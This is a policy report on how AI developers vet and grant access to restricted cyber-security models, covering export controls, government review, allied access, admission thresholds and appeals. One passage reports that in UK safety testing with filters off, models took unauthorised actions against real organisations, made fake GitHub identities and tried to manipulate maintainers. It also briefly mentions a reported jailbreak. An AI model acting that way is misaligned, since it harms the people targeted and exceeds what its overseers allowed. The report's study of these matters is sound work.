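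A third reason is to deny hostile states a direct advantage. A military intelligence service could use a model like Mythos to find zero-days faster than defenders patch them. The June order added less protection against this than its breadth suggests, because Anthropic already barred companies based in or controlled from China or Russia. Most of the additional people the order excluded came from countries Anthropic was willing to serve.

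The order did cover citizens of hostile states who live elsewhere, a group that location and ownership rules miss. Their governments may be able to pressure them through relatives at home. But citizenship is a crude measure of risk even for this group. A citizenship test excludes people who fled those governments, and an intelligence service can avoid it by recruiting someone with another passport. Background checks and limits on what each user can do would address the same danger without excluding everyone who shares a nationality.

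### The case against

Broad rules shut out genuine defenders. Anthropic had expanded Glasswing abroad only ten days before the directive, which barred all of its foreign partners from using Mythos 5, however carefully Anthropic had vetted them. More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Defenders lost access for weeks, but nobody has published a count of the attacks they could have stopped in that time.

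American defenders were affected too. The hospital's American staff lost the model because Anthropic could not separate them from their foreign colleagues. After the controls ended, the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding for Fable 5 users everywhere.

Another objection is that hospitals and banks all over the world may use routers or open-source libraries from excluded countries. If the makers can't use the best tools to find flaws, their customers abroad stay exposed too. The June controls lasted only 18 days, which was too short for this effect to show up in public vulnerability records.

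Anthropic's permanent ownership rule provides a better test. Mosk found that the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose relative to those of Chinese firms that the rule excludes. This fits the worry that excluded firms are leaving flaws in place, but it doesn't prove it. The Chinese firms may have had fewer flaws to find, fixed some without disclosing them, or used Chinese models. A developer could reduce the risk without giving these firms its model, by letting approved researchers use it to examine the firms' widely used products and report the flaws to them.

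The June episode most clearly supports the argument about allies, who learned that they could lose access overnight. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", but European users had no way to keep the models running. American organisations on the approved list regained access first.

Anthropic's contracts offer little protection against a repeat. Under the November terms, European customers deal with the company's Irish subsidiary, and Irish law governs the agreement. Anthropic must normally give 30 days' notice before ending a contract for convenience, but it can end one immediately if it reasonably believes the law prohibits the service. It can also suspend access for that reason, and accepts no liability for resulting losses.

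The US government has also signalled that it could still restrict access. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that the Commerce Department had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was referring to developers that don't follow the voluntary process for sharing new models with the government, set out in President Trump's executive order of 2 June. A power company in an allied country can comply fully with its own agreement and still lose access because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government.

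Such a company can still benefit from Mythos while it has access, particularly for finding and fixing flaws, because the patches remain if access ends. It takes a greater risk if its staff can't investigate a live attack without the model. For that work it needs a second tool, preferably an open-weight model on its own computers, which an American developer can't switch off remotely.

Anthropic could also record users' citizenship in advance, so that if another order came, it could cut off only the people the order covered. But employers would have to collect passport details from staff who had done nothing wrong, and the government would find it easier to exclude foreign citizens because most American customers would no longer notice. An exemption for the foreign employees of approved organisations, like the one Lutnick granted on 26 June, would keep more defenders at work without requiring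 a register of citizenship.

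## Governments as reviewers and applicants

The US government still influences who can use the strongest cyber models, even though it lifted its export controls in June 2026. It helps Anthropic review every application for Specialized Access, the highest CVP tier, and some of its agencies use Anthropic's models. The United States is therefore both a reviewer, which helps decide who else gets access, and an applicant, which wants access for its own staff. Other governments have so far appeared only as applicants.

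### How the US government reviews applicants

Anthropic's October rules did not specify which agency takes part in these reviews, what standard it applies or whether it can overrule the company. They also gave applicants no way to see or answer a government objection. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it during the review. Those who are refused can reapply, but they may not learn whether Anthropic or an agency objected, which makes it hard to know what evidence to add.

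The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to outside partners. Developers can also work with the government to choose these "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects classified American networks, decides which models are powerful enough to fall under the framework, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A legal analysis on Mondaq concluded that the order in effect gives the government a role in deciding who gets early access.

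The order does not mention Specialized Access, so the agencies it names may not be the ones that review CVP applicants. It says that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it gives rejected applicants no right they could enforce in court.

Officials had completed the framework by early August, but the White House planned to share it only with participating companies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). It was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. Nolan reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but that officials had not clearly defined either condition (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). A mix of officials would run the reviews instead of a single agency.

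The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that in late April the White House opposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos Preview, citing security concerns and limited computing power. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The company added about 150 organisations on 2 June, so the objection did not prevent an expansion, though it may have delayed it or changed who was included.

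The second decision came on 26 June, when the Commerce Department let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again. The list had more than 100 American companies, agencies and other institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). US officials had also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Foreign ties evidently matter to the government, but applicants have no published rule on which ties are too close.

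### Defenders, safety testers and offensive users

A public body may want a restricted model to protect systems, to test the model's safety or to attack other people's systems. One agency can have more than one of these purposes. The NSA got Mythos through Project Glasswing and, according to GovConWire, a US official described the agency's use of it as authorised testing of internal networks. That work is defensive, but the NSA could use the same skills against a foreign network.

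CISA, the main US civilian agency for cyber defence, still lacked access to Mythos Preview two weeks after the model's launch, although other American agencies were using it, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported in June that CISA had gained access about a week earlier, without clear White House guidance on how to use the model. By July, CISA was using Mythos to look for flaws in government code, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026).

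Safety testers may need a model with fewer safeguards than defenders do, because they are trying to find out what it can do without them. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important cyber filters turned off. Nolan reported that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and tried to manipulate real maintainers. AISI then began building stronger network controls and real-time monitoring. A developer that gives a government tester access therefore needs to examine the test environment as well as the tester's intentions.

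### What Anthropic asks of public bodies

For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks government red teams for the same evidence as companies' in-house teams, except proof of a security program. Someone with authority over the systems must approve each test in advance. This requirement matters especially for national cyber agencies, because they often protect systems they don't own. An agency that wants to test a private power company's network by attacking it, for example, will normally need the company's permission. An agency that only investigates intrusions and analyses malware can apply for Defense Access instead and avoid the red team requirements.

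In October, Anthropic said it was more cautious about organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass on or repurpose the capabilities. It weighs this as one factor in its decisions and does not ban these organisations outright. Anthropic did not define "primarily" or say whether it treats a contractor that secures computers in military hospitals differently from one that builds cyberweapons.

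Anthropic has admitted organisations that do this kind of work. Its limited-access program included the NSA and Booz Allen, a consultancy with large defence and intelligence contracts. On 30 November, Anthropic extended access further (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders*, 2026). Security teams in the US public sector can now apply through the CVP to use Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in AWS GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon's cloud for sensitive government work.

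GovCloud is the first cloud region where approved customers can use Mythos on work covered by ITAR, the US export rules for military technology. A team that maintains software for a weapons system could therefore use Mythos to look for flaws in that software. US citizens operate the infrastructure, and foreign governments are not eligible. The offer is for cyber defence, so it doesn't contradict the October caution, but it shows that Anthropic does not rule out all military work.

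Anthropic's announcement gives one example of what such teams might gain. A single Booz Allen analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight systems in twelve days, work that, according to the announcement, would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. The announcement reports the speed of the review but not how many of the flaws it found were fixed.

### How OpenAI treats governments

OpenAI's Daybreak application form includes a question about government work, and the company also has a separate program for public bodies, Government Trusted Access for Cyber. South Korea's science ministry joined that program in May, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations including Korean firms and government*.

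OpenAI has also approached governments itself. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led its talks with the EU, wrote to the European Commission to offer access to a new model, and the company began contacting member states. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Osborne as saying the aim was to defend European institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure.

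In September, OpenAI counted defence organisations and law enforcement among Daybreak's approved users. It therefore accepts some customers of the kind Anthropic treats with caution. OpenAI hasn't published its suitability checks, so we can't tell whether they are stricter for these customers.

### How the EU's cybersecurity agency got access

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began using Mythos about five months after Anthropic announced the model. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a public hearing, citing short notice. Euro-area finance ministers also demanded access, because Mythos had found flaws in software that European banks and governments used.

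The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reported that the European Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic and sent officials to San Francisco in late May. That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

A source told Agence Europe that the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep its access secure (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). An ENISA official confirmed that the agency had no active access yet (Digital Watch, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*). The June export controls then interrupted these arrangements. Constantin described ENISA as cut off, but it had probably lost promised access rather than a model it was already using.

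On 10 September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). ENISA could use it only for defence and did not have the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

The export controls were in force for only 18 of the about 100 days between the offer and this confirmation. The talks on secure access took some of the remaining time, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on access for foreign partners after the controls ended. It is unclear how much each cause contributed to the delay.

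European law probably did not prompt the offer. The Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on the most powerful general-purpose models until 2 August, two months after Anthropic offered access. But the new powers may have helped complete the deal, since the Commission said it would seek access to models if necessary.

ENISA waited about a month at most for GPT-5.6-Cyber, a restricted model that OpenAI introduced in August. It had received the model by 10 September, according to Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a fairer comparison with Mythos 5, which was also restricted, than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ENISA got within about a week of its general release on 3 September.

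The Commission and ENISA are planning a secure platform for testing advanced models and want it ready by the end of 2026. With it, they could settle security arrangements faster next time, but they would still need permission from the developer and possibly the US government.

### The UK, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine

The UK got access first, through AISI, which had tested Anthropic's models before Mythos existed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily contact with British and American government testers during critical periods. In April, a South Korean legislator complained that Britain had Mythos and South Korea did not, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Actively Seeking Participation in "Project Glasswing"*. AISI was testing Mythos 5 by July, about two months before ENISA. It had not received Mythos 5.1 by September,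 an insider told Techzine.

Japan negotiated with the US government for access to Mythos Preview. On 12 May, Japan's three largest banks met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Tokyo, and the American side said it would consider their request positively, according to *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. That same day, Bessent told Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, that access would come within two weeks, according to *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*. On 2 June, Katayama announced that the government and some financial institutions had received access to Mythos Preview, as agreed with the US Treasury. Japan had also gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to a transcript from Japan's Financial Services Agency (2026).

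South Korea's internet security agency, KISA, joined Project Glasswing in early June, Reuters reported. Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and SK Telecom also joined. The export controls came about ten days later. The South Korean members had received their login credentials but had not begun active use, according to Herald Business.

Ukraine's government received OpenAI's Daybreak offer in September. Of these countries, only Ukraine is outside NATO and the EU and has no defence treaty with the United States.

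| Applicant | Date in 2026 and model | Known terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK (AISI) | By April, Mythos Preview; by July, Mythos 5 | Safety testing | Tested both models |
| Japan (government and some financial institutions) | 2 June, Mythos Preview | Agreed with the US Treasury | Access granted |
| South Korea (KISA) | Early June, Mythos | Membership of Project Glasswing | Export controls intervened before active use |
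| EU (ENISA) | Offered around 1 June; Mythos 5 confirmed 10 September | Defensive use only | Testing in September |
| Ukraine (government) | 23 September, Daybreak | Defence of civilian infrastructure | Offer made |

### Whether alliances predict access

The governments known to have received Mythos are mostly American allies. NATO is a Glasswing member, according to Techzine, and Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* reported that Japan's digital minister welcomed the expansion to "like-minded nations". But alliances don't explain the timing of access. The UK, Japan and South Korea all have defence treaties with the United States, yet the UK had Mythos about two months before the other two.

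AISI's existing work with Anthropic better explains this lead, because a developer that already trusts an agency with unreleased models has less to negotiate when it builds a more dangerous one. Japan is the clearest case of access through a bilateral deal, since its finance minister credited Bessent with largely keeping a promise about access to a private company's model.

Market size explains less, because the EU waited longest despite having a much larger economy than the UK, Japan or South Korea. Business ties may have helped Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, which had invested in Anthropic. Korea JoongAng Daily called their admission a natural extension of that relationship. Those ties do not explain why KISA, a public agency, was admitted with them.

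Ukraine received an offer from OpenAI without a formal US alliance, but it is still a close American partner. The comparison doesn't include India, whose very large market and lack of a US defence treaty would make it easier to separate the effects of alliances and market size. It also leaves out governments that asked privately and were turned down. With so few cases, we can say only that good relations with Washington seem to help a government get access, and that existing agreements and direct negotiation seem to determine how soon.

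### The case for a government check

An intelligence agency may know things that Anthropic could not learn from a certificate or company register, such as that a testing firm shares staff with a criminal group, or that foreign spies have already broken into an applicant's network. A government can also demand records, investigate misuse and prosecute it. These advantages matter most for Specialized Access, whose users can practise attacks on power grids and payment networks.

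The government also has reasons to widen access. In the June order, President Trump told CISA to help agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including the most powerful models where appropriate. Officials therefore have to consider the harm of leaving defenders without help as well as the risk of admitting the wrong applicant.

### The case against

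Officials may reward friends or punish opponents. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) takes its title from an administration official's remark about Anthropic after the June export controls. Officials accused the company of failing to honour the executive order, while Anthropic said it had received explicit approval to release Fable. The Pentagon had also designated the company a supply-chain risk in a separate dispute. The remark does not prove that the controls were retaliation, because the government was also responding to a reported jailbreak. Defenders who had no part in the dispute still lost their tools.

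The government is also a user with its own interests. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reported that the NSA was already using Mythos when officials objected, because computing power was limited, to more companies joining. More customers could have slowed the NSA's service. An intelligence agency may also prefer some foreign networks to stay vulnerable, which makes it a poor judge of whether their defenders should get help.

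Secrecy makes such conflicts hard to detect. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", Nolan reported. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, wants a civilian agency to oversee advanced AI in public view. Both were criticising the rules for reviewing models, but their objection also applies to reviewing applicants under an unpublished standard.

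Defenders abroad face a further problem because American officials help decide whether they get access to the models. A French grid operator cannot vote in American elections, and the French government has no formal role in the review. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated by their new dependence on Washington.

A narrower government role could keep much of the benefit. US agencies could warn Anthropic about specific dangers by a fixed deadline and leave the decision to the company. Anthropic could then tell the applicant the general reason for any objection. If the evidence were classified, an independent lawyer with security clearance could challenge it on the applicant's behalf, as special advocates do in some British and Canadian immigration cases. For foreign applicants, Anthropic could also ask the cyber agency of the applicant's own country, which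 may know more about a local power company than US officials do.

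## Setting the bar and handling refusals

An admission check can wrongly refuse a genuine defender or wrongly admit someone who misuses the access or passes it on. A stricter check prevents some wrongful admissions but causes more wrongful refusals, so the developer has to decide how many defenders it will turn away to stop one bad applicant.

### When to admit an applicant

Let p be the chance that an applicant will misuse or leak the access. Let B be the benefit of admitting a genuine defender and H the harm of a wrongful admission, measured in the same unit, such as dollars of damage. A developer that admits the applicant gains B with probability 1 − p and loses H with probability p. If it refuses, it gains and loses nothing. Admission is therefore worthwhile when

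(1 − p) × B > p × H

which rearranges to

p < B / (B + H)

If a wrongful admission does 99 times as much harm as admitting a genuine defender does good, the developer should admit only applicants whose chance of misusing or leaking the access is below 1/(1 + 99), or 1%.

As in the comparison of vendors and utilities, B counts only the benefit that access adds. H likewise excludes harm a criminal could do with another model. The chance p covers carelessness as well as dishonesty, because a thief can steal an honest firm's login. Good security controls therefore lower p, and monitoring that catches misuse early lowers H.

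The best public evidence on B comes from Project Glasswing, whose partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because the count comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. But many partners are large organisations with staff to run the searches, so a typical applicant would probably find much less. Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone fixes it. There is no comparable public figure for H.

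A developer's own interests may also lead it to set the bar too high. The developer faces bad publicity, lawsuits and perhaps new government controls if an approved user attacks a hospital. Refusing a good applicant loses it a customer, but mostly harms the applicant and the people the applicant protects. OpenAI passes some of the legal risk to its members. As of August, its *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, the contract for participating organisations, made most members cover third-party claims if someone used their credentials in breach of the terms, and the usual limits on a customer's liability did not apply.

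### A lenient check and a strict check

Suppose 10,000 people and organisations apply, and 1% of them are bad. Suppose also that a lenient check passes 95% of genuine applicants and 10% of bad ones, while a strict check passes 70% of genuine applicants and 2% of bad ones.

| | Lenient check | Strict check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine defenders admitted, out of 9,900 | 9,405 | 6,930 | 2,475 |
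| Bad applicants admitted, out of 100 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The strict check refuses 2,475 more defenders to stop 8 more bad applicants. This is worthwhile only if one wrongful admission does over 309 times as much harm as one defender's access does good. If access lets the average defender prevent $10,000 in damage, the average wrongful admission would have to cause about $3.1 million in damage. A successful attack on a hospital can cost far more than that, but the average also includes bad applicants who achieve nothing.

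The admission rule gives the same answer. If everyone who passes the strict check would also pass the lenient one, 2,483 applicants pass only the lenient check, and 8 of them are bad. Each of these applicants therefore has a 0.32% chance of being bad, and B/(B + H) is also 0.32% when H is 309 times B.

The lenient check is much easier to justify. It refuses 495 defenders to stop 90 bad applicants, so it is better than admitting everyone if admitting a bad applicant does more than 5.5 times as much harm as admitting a defender does good.

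These results depend heavily on the share of applicants who are bad. At 5% instead of 1%, the strict check would be worthwhile if a wrongful admission did at least 59 times as much harm as a defender's access did good. At 0.1%, it would have to do about 3,100 times as much. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the share of its applicants that turned out to be bad.

The strict check makes most sense where admitting the wrong person could do the most harm. A user who can practise attacks on power grids could do much more damage than one who can only analyse malware and confirm known flaws. This supports both companies' decision to demand more proof for their higher tiers, and it means a developer should be slow to extend those demands to the lowest tier.

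### Equal honesty and unequal refusal

Suppose half of the 9,900 genuine applicants have a public record of security work, and the strict check passes 98% of them and 42% of the rest.

| | Genuine applicants | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| With public records | 4,950 | 4,851 | 99 |
| Without public records | 4,950 | 2,079 | 2,871 |
| Total | 9,900 | 6,930 | 2,970 |

Everyone in the table is honest, and the totals are the same as before, but applicants without records account for 97% of the wrongful refusals. This can happen without prejudice, because reviewers can judge only the evidence they see, and some kinds of work leave very little. A hospital's incident responder may spend ten years on confidential cases, while a bug bounty hunter with two years' experience has a page of credited findings.

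A missing record is some evidence that an applicant is an impostor, since impostors are less likely than defenders to have one. But even if all 100 bad applicants lacked records, they would be only 2% of the 5,050 applicants without them. If the harm from admitting one bad applicant is less than about 50 times the benefit of admitting one defender, the developer should admit the whole group without a further check. If the harm is greater, the developer needs further evidence, which doesn't have to be public.

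### Ways to reduce wrongful refusals

The simplest remedy is to accept other evidence. Anthropic already does this for small testing firms, which can submit redacted client documents if they have no accreditation. If a similar option raised the pass rate for applicants without records from 42% to 80%, the developer would admit 1,881 more defenders. Even if it also admitted three more bad applicants, the change would be worthwhile unless admitting one bad applicant did over 627 times as much harm as admitting one defender did good.

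A member the developer already trusts could also vouch for the applicant. A former colleague may know more about the applicant's honesty than any certificate shows. The recommendation is more credible if the person giving it has something to lose, for example if the developer will re-examine that person's access after any misuse. But if the penalty is too heavy, members will vouch only for close friends. Vouching also doesn't help a capable defender who doesn't know any members.

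Partial access reduces the possible harm more than the benefit. Since 21 August, Anthropic has let customers on its Enterprise plan scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. They get a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but they can't prompt the model to write an exploit.

Suppose a wrongful admission with full access does 300 times as much harm as a defender's access does good. The limit on p, the chance that an applicant will misuse the model, is then 1/301, or 0.33%. If a scanner provides 40% of the benefit of full access and 2% of the harm, its limit is 0.4/(0.4 + 6), or 6.25%. The developer should therefore refuse full access to an applicant with a 2% chance of misuse but allow them to use the scanner. Some defenders would still need more than a scanner, which is little use for investigating a live attack.

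Under probation, a new member starts with limited permissions and gains more after a period of good conduct. Helton (2026) points out in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that banks do something similar. They check a new customer's identity, learn the customer's normal activity so they can spot anything unusual, and watch high-risk customers more closely. OpenAI advises most companies to start with Blue, its lower tier.

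Good conduct at a lower tier may not show much about how someone will behave at a higher one. The model that Blue users had in August declined nearly all the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, so those users had few chances to show they could do riskier work responsibly. A patient attacker can also behave well for months. Anthropic's lists of evidence for Red Team Access do not include a clean record under Defense Access, so the company's lower tier isn't a formal probation.

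### How long applicants wait

A slow decision does some of the same harm as a refusal. If defenders get a model six months before attackers get a similar one, an applicant who waits six weeks for approval loses about a quarter of that head start.

In October, Anthropic aimed to send every CVP applicant a decision or a request for more information within seven business days. By early December it had replaced this with separate targets.

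| | Anthropic, 2 December 2026 | OpenAI, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target for a decision | Two days for Defense Access; two weeks for Red Team Access, currently slower because of high demand; none for Specialized Access | None published |
| New attempt after a refusal | After seven days | If the verification page offers one |
| Appeal | None described | Support staff cannot override a verification decision |
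| Explanation | No published list of reasons | No details of the checks behind a result |

The Red Team backlog is less harmful because Anthropic gives applicants any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of the application. In the meantime, a company's testers can analyse malware but can't develop exploits. Anthropic tells overdue applicants that they don't need to contact support or reapply, but it doesn't give them a new date.

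Customers who use Claude through another company's cloud get Mythos about five business days after approval, so they can wait more than a week even when the decision takes only two days.

OpenAI says that the identity check may be quick, but that the final timing depends on a broader review. Organisations that need financial help can apply for subsidised access through the form *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, where OpenAI warns that applying does not guarantee funding, access or a particular timeline.

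### Reasons for refusal

In October, Anthropic published five factors that could lead it to refuse an organisation:

- The organisation's main business is not cyber defence.
- Anthropic cannot confirm who the organisation is or what it does.
- The place where it operates creates legal problems, or a risk that someone will divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access.
- It primarily serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.
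- It does not meet the higher requirements of the tier it applied for.

By 2 December, Anthropic had removed this list from its help page, apparently without moving it to another public page. Applicants can't tell whether Anthropic has stopped using these factors or only stopped publishing them.

The December page tells unsuccessful applicants to reapply if something has changed or they have stronger evidence, and to check that they used the right account and the right type of verification. This advice helps a tester who forgot to attach a certificate, but not a company that Anthropic refused because of its military customers. That company could keep sending better certificates without learning the reason for the refusal.

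OpenAI has become slightly more flexible about retries. In August, it told applicants that verification "does not support retries or appeals". By late November, they could retry if the verification page allowed it.

Secrecy makes fraud checks harder to evade, but a developer can give the general reason for a refusal without revealing how those checks work. An applicant whose passport photo was blurred needs to do something different from one whose work falls outside the program. OpenAI's message to unsuccessful individuals, as several of them have quoted it, covers both cases: "Your identity couldn’t be verified or your account is ineligible at this time."

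### Losing access after approval

Both companies can withdraw access at their sole discretion. Under its December wording, Anthropic may do so at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. Its October wording was broader and did not mention violations. OpenAI's August contract gives the company more freedom than Anthropic's December wording. OpenAI can suspend or end an organisation's access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary to protect its services or its business. It can also demand more documents or impose new conditions.

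Immediate suspension is sensible when a thief may be using an account. It is harder to justify for a paperwork problem, because an incident response team could lose access to the model during an attack.

OpenAI explains some removals better than refusals. If an individual loses access because of a change in plan or security settings, OpenAI notifies them which requirement the account no longer meets. They can fix the problem and request access again, but OpenAI does not guarantee approval.

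### What applicants report

Some applicants have been approved quickly and easily. In April, Anthropic's safeguards blocked Helton, a security practitioner, from using Claude to look for patterns in the settings for Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code. Helton applied to the CVP and was approved a few days later. The security website AppSec Santa (2026) described a researcher who was blocked in the morning and had CVP approval that afternoon.

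The two companies can also reach different decisions about the same person. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported that the CVP had verified them instantly, but that OpenAI then rejected their individual application even though they had passed Persona's identity check. A teammate got into OpenAI's program after several attempts on different devices. The researcher suspected a bug caused by an earlier application on the wrong form, but support staff said they could not explain the result.

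Other complaints come from former members. One user had Daybreak Blue for more than a month before losing it through a technical error by OpenAI, according to *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*. The user reapplied as instructed and failed. Support staff called the new result definitive and said they could not restore the earlier approval.

In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, another user described losing access in July because their account was no longer on an eligible paid plan. They bought one and tried again, but received neither an approval nor a clear refusal on the page. OpenAI had told the user by email to contact support about any error, but support said it couldn't override the result.

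OpenAI does accept appeals when it closes an entire account, but they may not help much. A cybersecurity recruiter said in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive* that OpenAI had closed their account after they pasted in the résumés of candidates for red team jobs. The recruiter appealed and received what looked like a form letter. OpenAI may have had other evidence, so the recruiter's story doesn't prove that the closure was a mistake.

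We can't estimate from these stories how often either company refuses genuine defenders. They come from people who posted on a support forum, usually because they had a problem, and from people who wrote about being approved, so they aren't a representative sample. Neither company publishes an acceptance rate, and we can't calculate one from OpenAI's September count of 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces because OpenAI didn't give the number of applications.

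Developers may not know how often they wrongly refuse applicants, because they can watch what admitted users do but never see what refused applicants would have done. A developer could find out by giving closely monitored access to a random sample of applicants who narrowly failed. In the earlier example, the strict check was worthwhile only if more than 0.32% of these borderline applicants would misuse the model. If about 930 of them used it and none misused it, the developer could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.32%, provided its monitoring would catch any misuse.

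### What a fair refusal procedure contains

- The notice gives the general reason for the refusal and says whether the applicant can fix the problem.
- It lists other evidence the developer would accept, including evidence that isn't public.
- The developer sets a deadline for its decision and gives a new date if it misses the first.
- A person who did not make the original decision can review it and change it.
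- Applicants keep any lower level of access they qualify for during the review.
- Members get a warning and time to respond before they lose access, except in an emergency.
- If the developer removes someone by mistake, it restores their access without a new application.
- The developer regularly publishes the number of applications, refusals and reversed decisions for each tier and type of applicant.

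## How open-source maintainers fare

Open-source maintainers would be among the first defenders admitted if AI developers ranked applicants only by reach. One volunteer's library may run inside thousands of companies' products, so a single fix can protect all of those companies' customers once it is installed. But many projects can't apply as organisations, because they have no registration number, company domain, budget or anyone who can sign a contract. Their contributors may live in a dozen countries and know each other only by username.

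Most widely used projects also depend on very few people. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in 94% of the projects the Linux Foundation and Harvard studied, fewer than 10 developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. Some of these developers are paid to work on their projects, but few people can deal with a surge of bug reports.

### Applying alone or through a foundation

If a compression library has two volunteer maintainers, one in Prague and one in Tehran, each has to apply to the CVP as an individual. The maintainer in Prague can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access. The one in Tehran can get neither, because Anthropic doesn't serve Iran.

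Defense Access suits the maintainer in Prague better than these limits suggest. Unlike the public models, it allows the maintainer to confirm that a reported flaw is real, which is the first thing a maintainer has to do with each new report. But the maintainer has to pay for a Claude plan, and the approval covers one person rather than the project. The Claude Security scanner would also be useful, but a volunteer project is unlikely to have the Enterprise plan it requires.

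A foundation can handle the paperwork because it is a legal entity with staff and a bank account. The Linux Foundation, for example, joined Project Glasswing at launch. By August, Anthropic had given credits to the open-source security foundations in Glasswing and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Other funding comes through Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation initiative for securing critical open-source software. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, OpenAI and GitHub together committed $12.5 million to it, according to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*. In May, the PHP Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports the programming language PHP, announced that an Alpha-Omega grant would fund a full-time security specialist for six months to act as a "trusted intermediary" between security researchers and maintainers.

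Volker Dusch took the post and reported his early results in the PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026). The project had scanned more than 300 of the most downloaded PHP packages and shared hundreds of possible vulnerabilities with maintainers, who had already published nearly 100 fixes. Dusch counted a change made in about 200 repositories as one fix.

Dusch could use AI models with extended "Cyber" capabilities, so maintainers benefited from them without applying for access themselves. This mattered for some complex flaws, where the models available to maintainers were unable or refused to help them work on an exploit. Dusch's team also contributes to Scrutineer, a tool that makes it easier for people with access to restricted models to scan projects on behalf of others.

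This route is weak because it depends on a few people's time. In June, Dusch had not yet been able to do much for PHP itself. A small project outside any foundation may have nobody in this role.

### Credits and engineering help

Anthropic and OpenAI also offer maintainers help outside their ordinary access tiers. None of the programs below has a published minimum number of users or downloads, so a maintainer can't tell in advance whether a project is important enough to qualify.

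| Program | Who can get help | What it provides | What it has delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender Advantage Fund (Anthropic, August 2026) | Organisations that help maintainers secure their software | $35 million in Claude credits | A few large pilot grants planned at launch, with recipients to be named later |
| Anthropic's own scans | Widely used projects that Anthropic chooses | Private reports of flaws | See the patching figures below |
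| Patch the Planet (OpenAI, June 2026) | Maintainers of critical projects, by application | A week of an engineer's time, patches and AI subscriptions | 472 accepted patches by early November |
| Daybreak access credits (OpenAI, September 2026) | Maintainers, nonprofits and critical infrastructure operators, by application | Subsidised access | No separate count of maintainers at launch |
| Cybersecurity Grant Program (OpenAI, credits committed April 2026) | Teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source or critical systems | $10 million in credits | First four named recipients were security companies |

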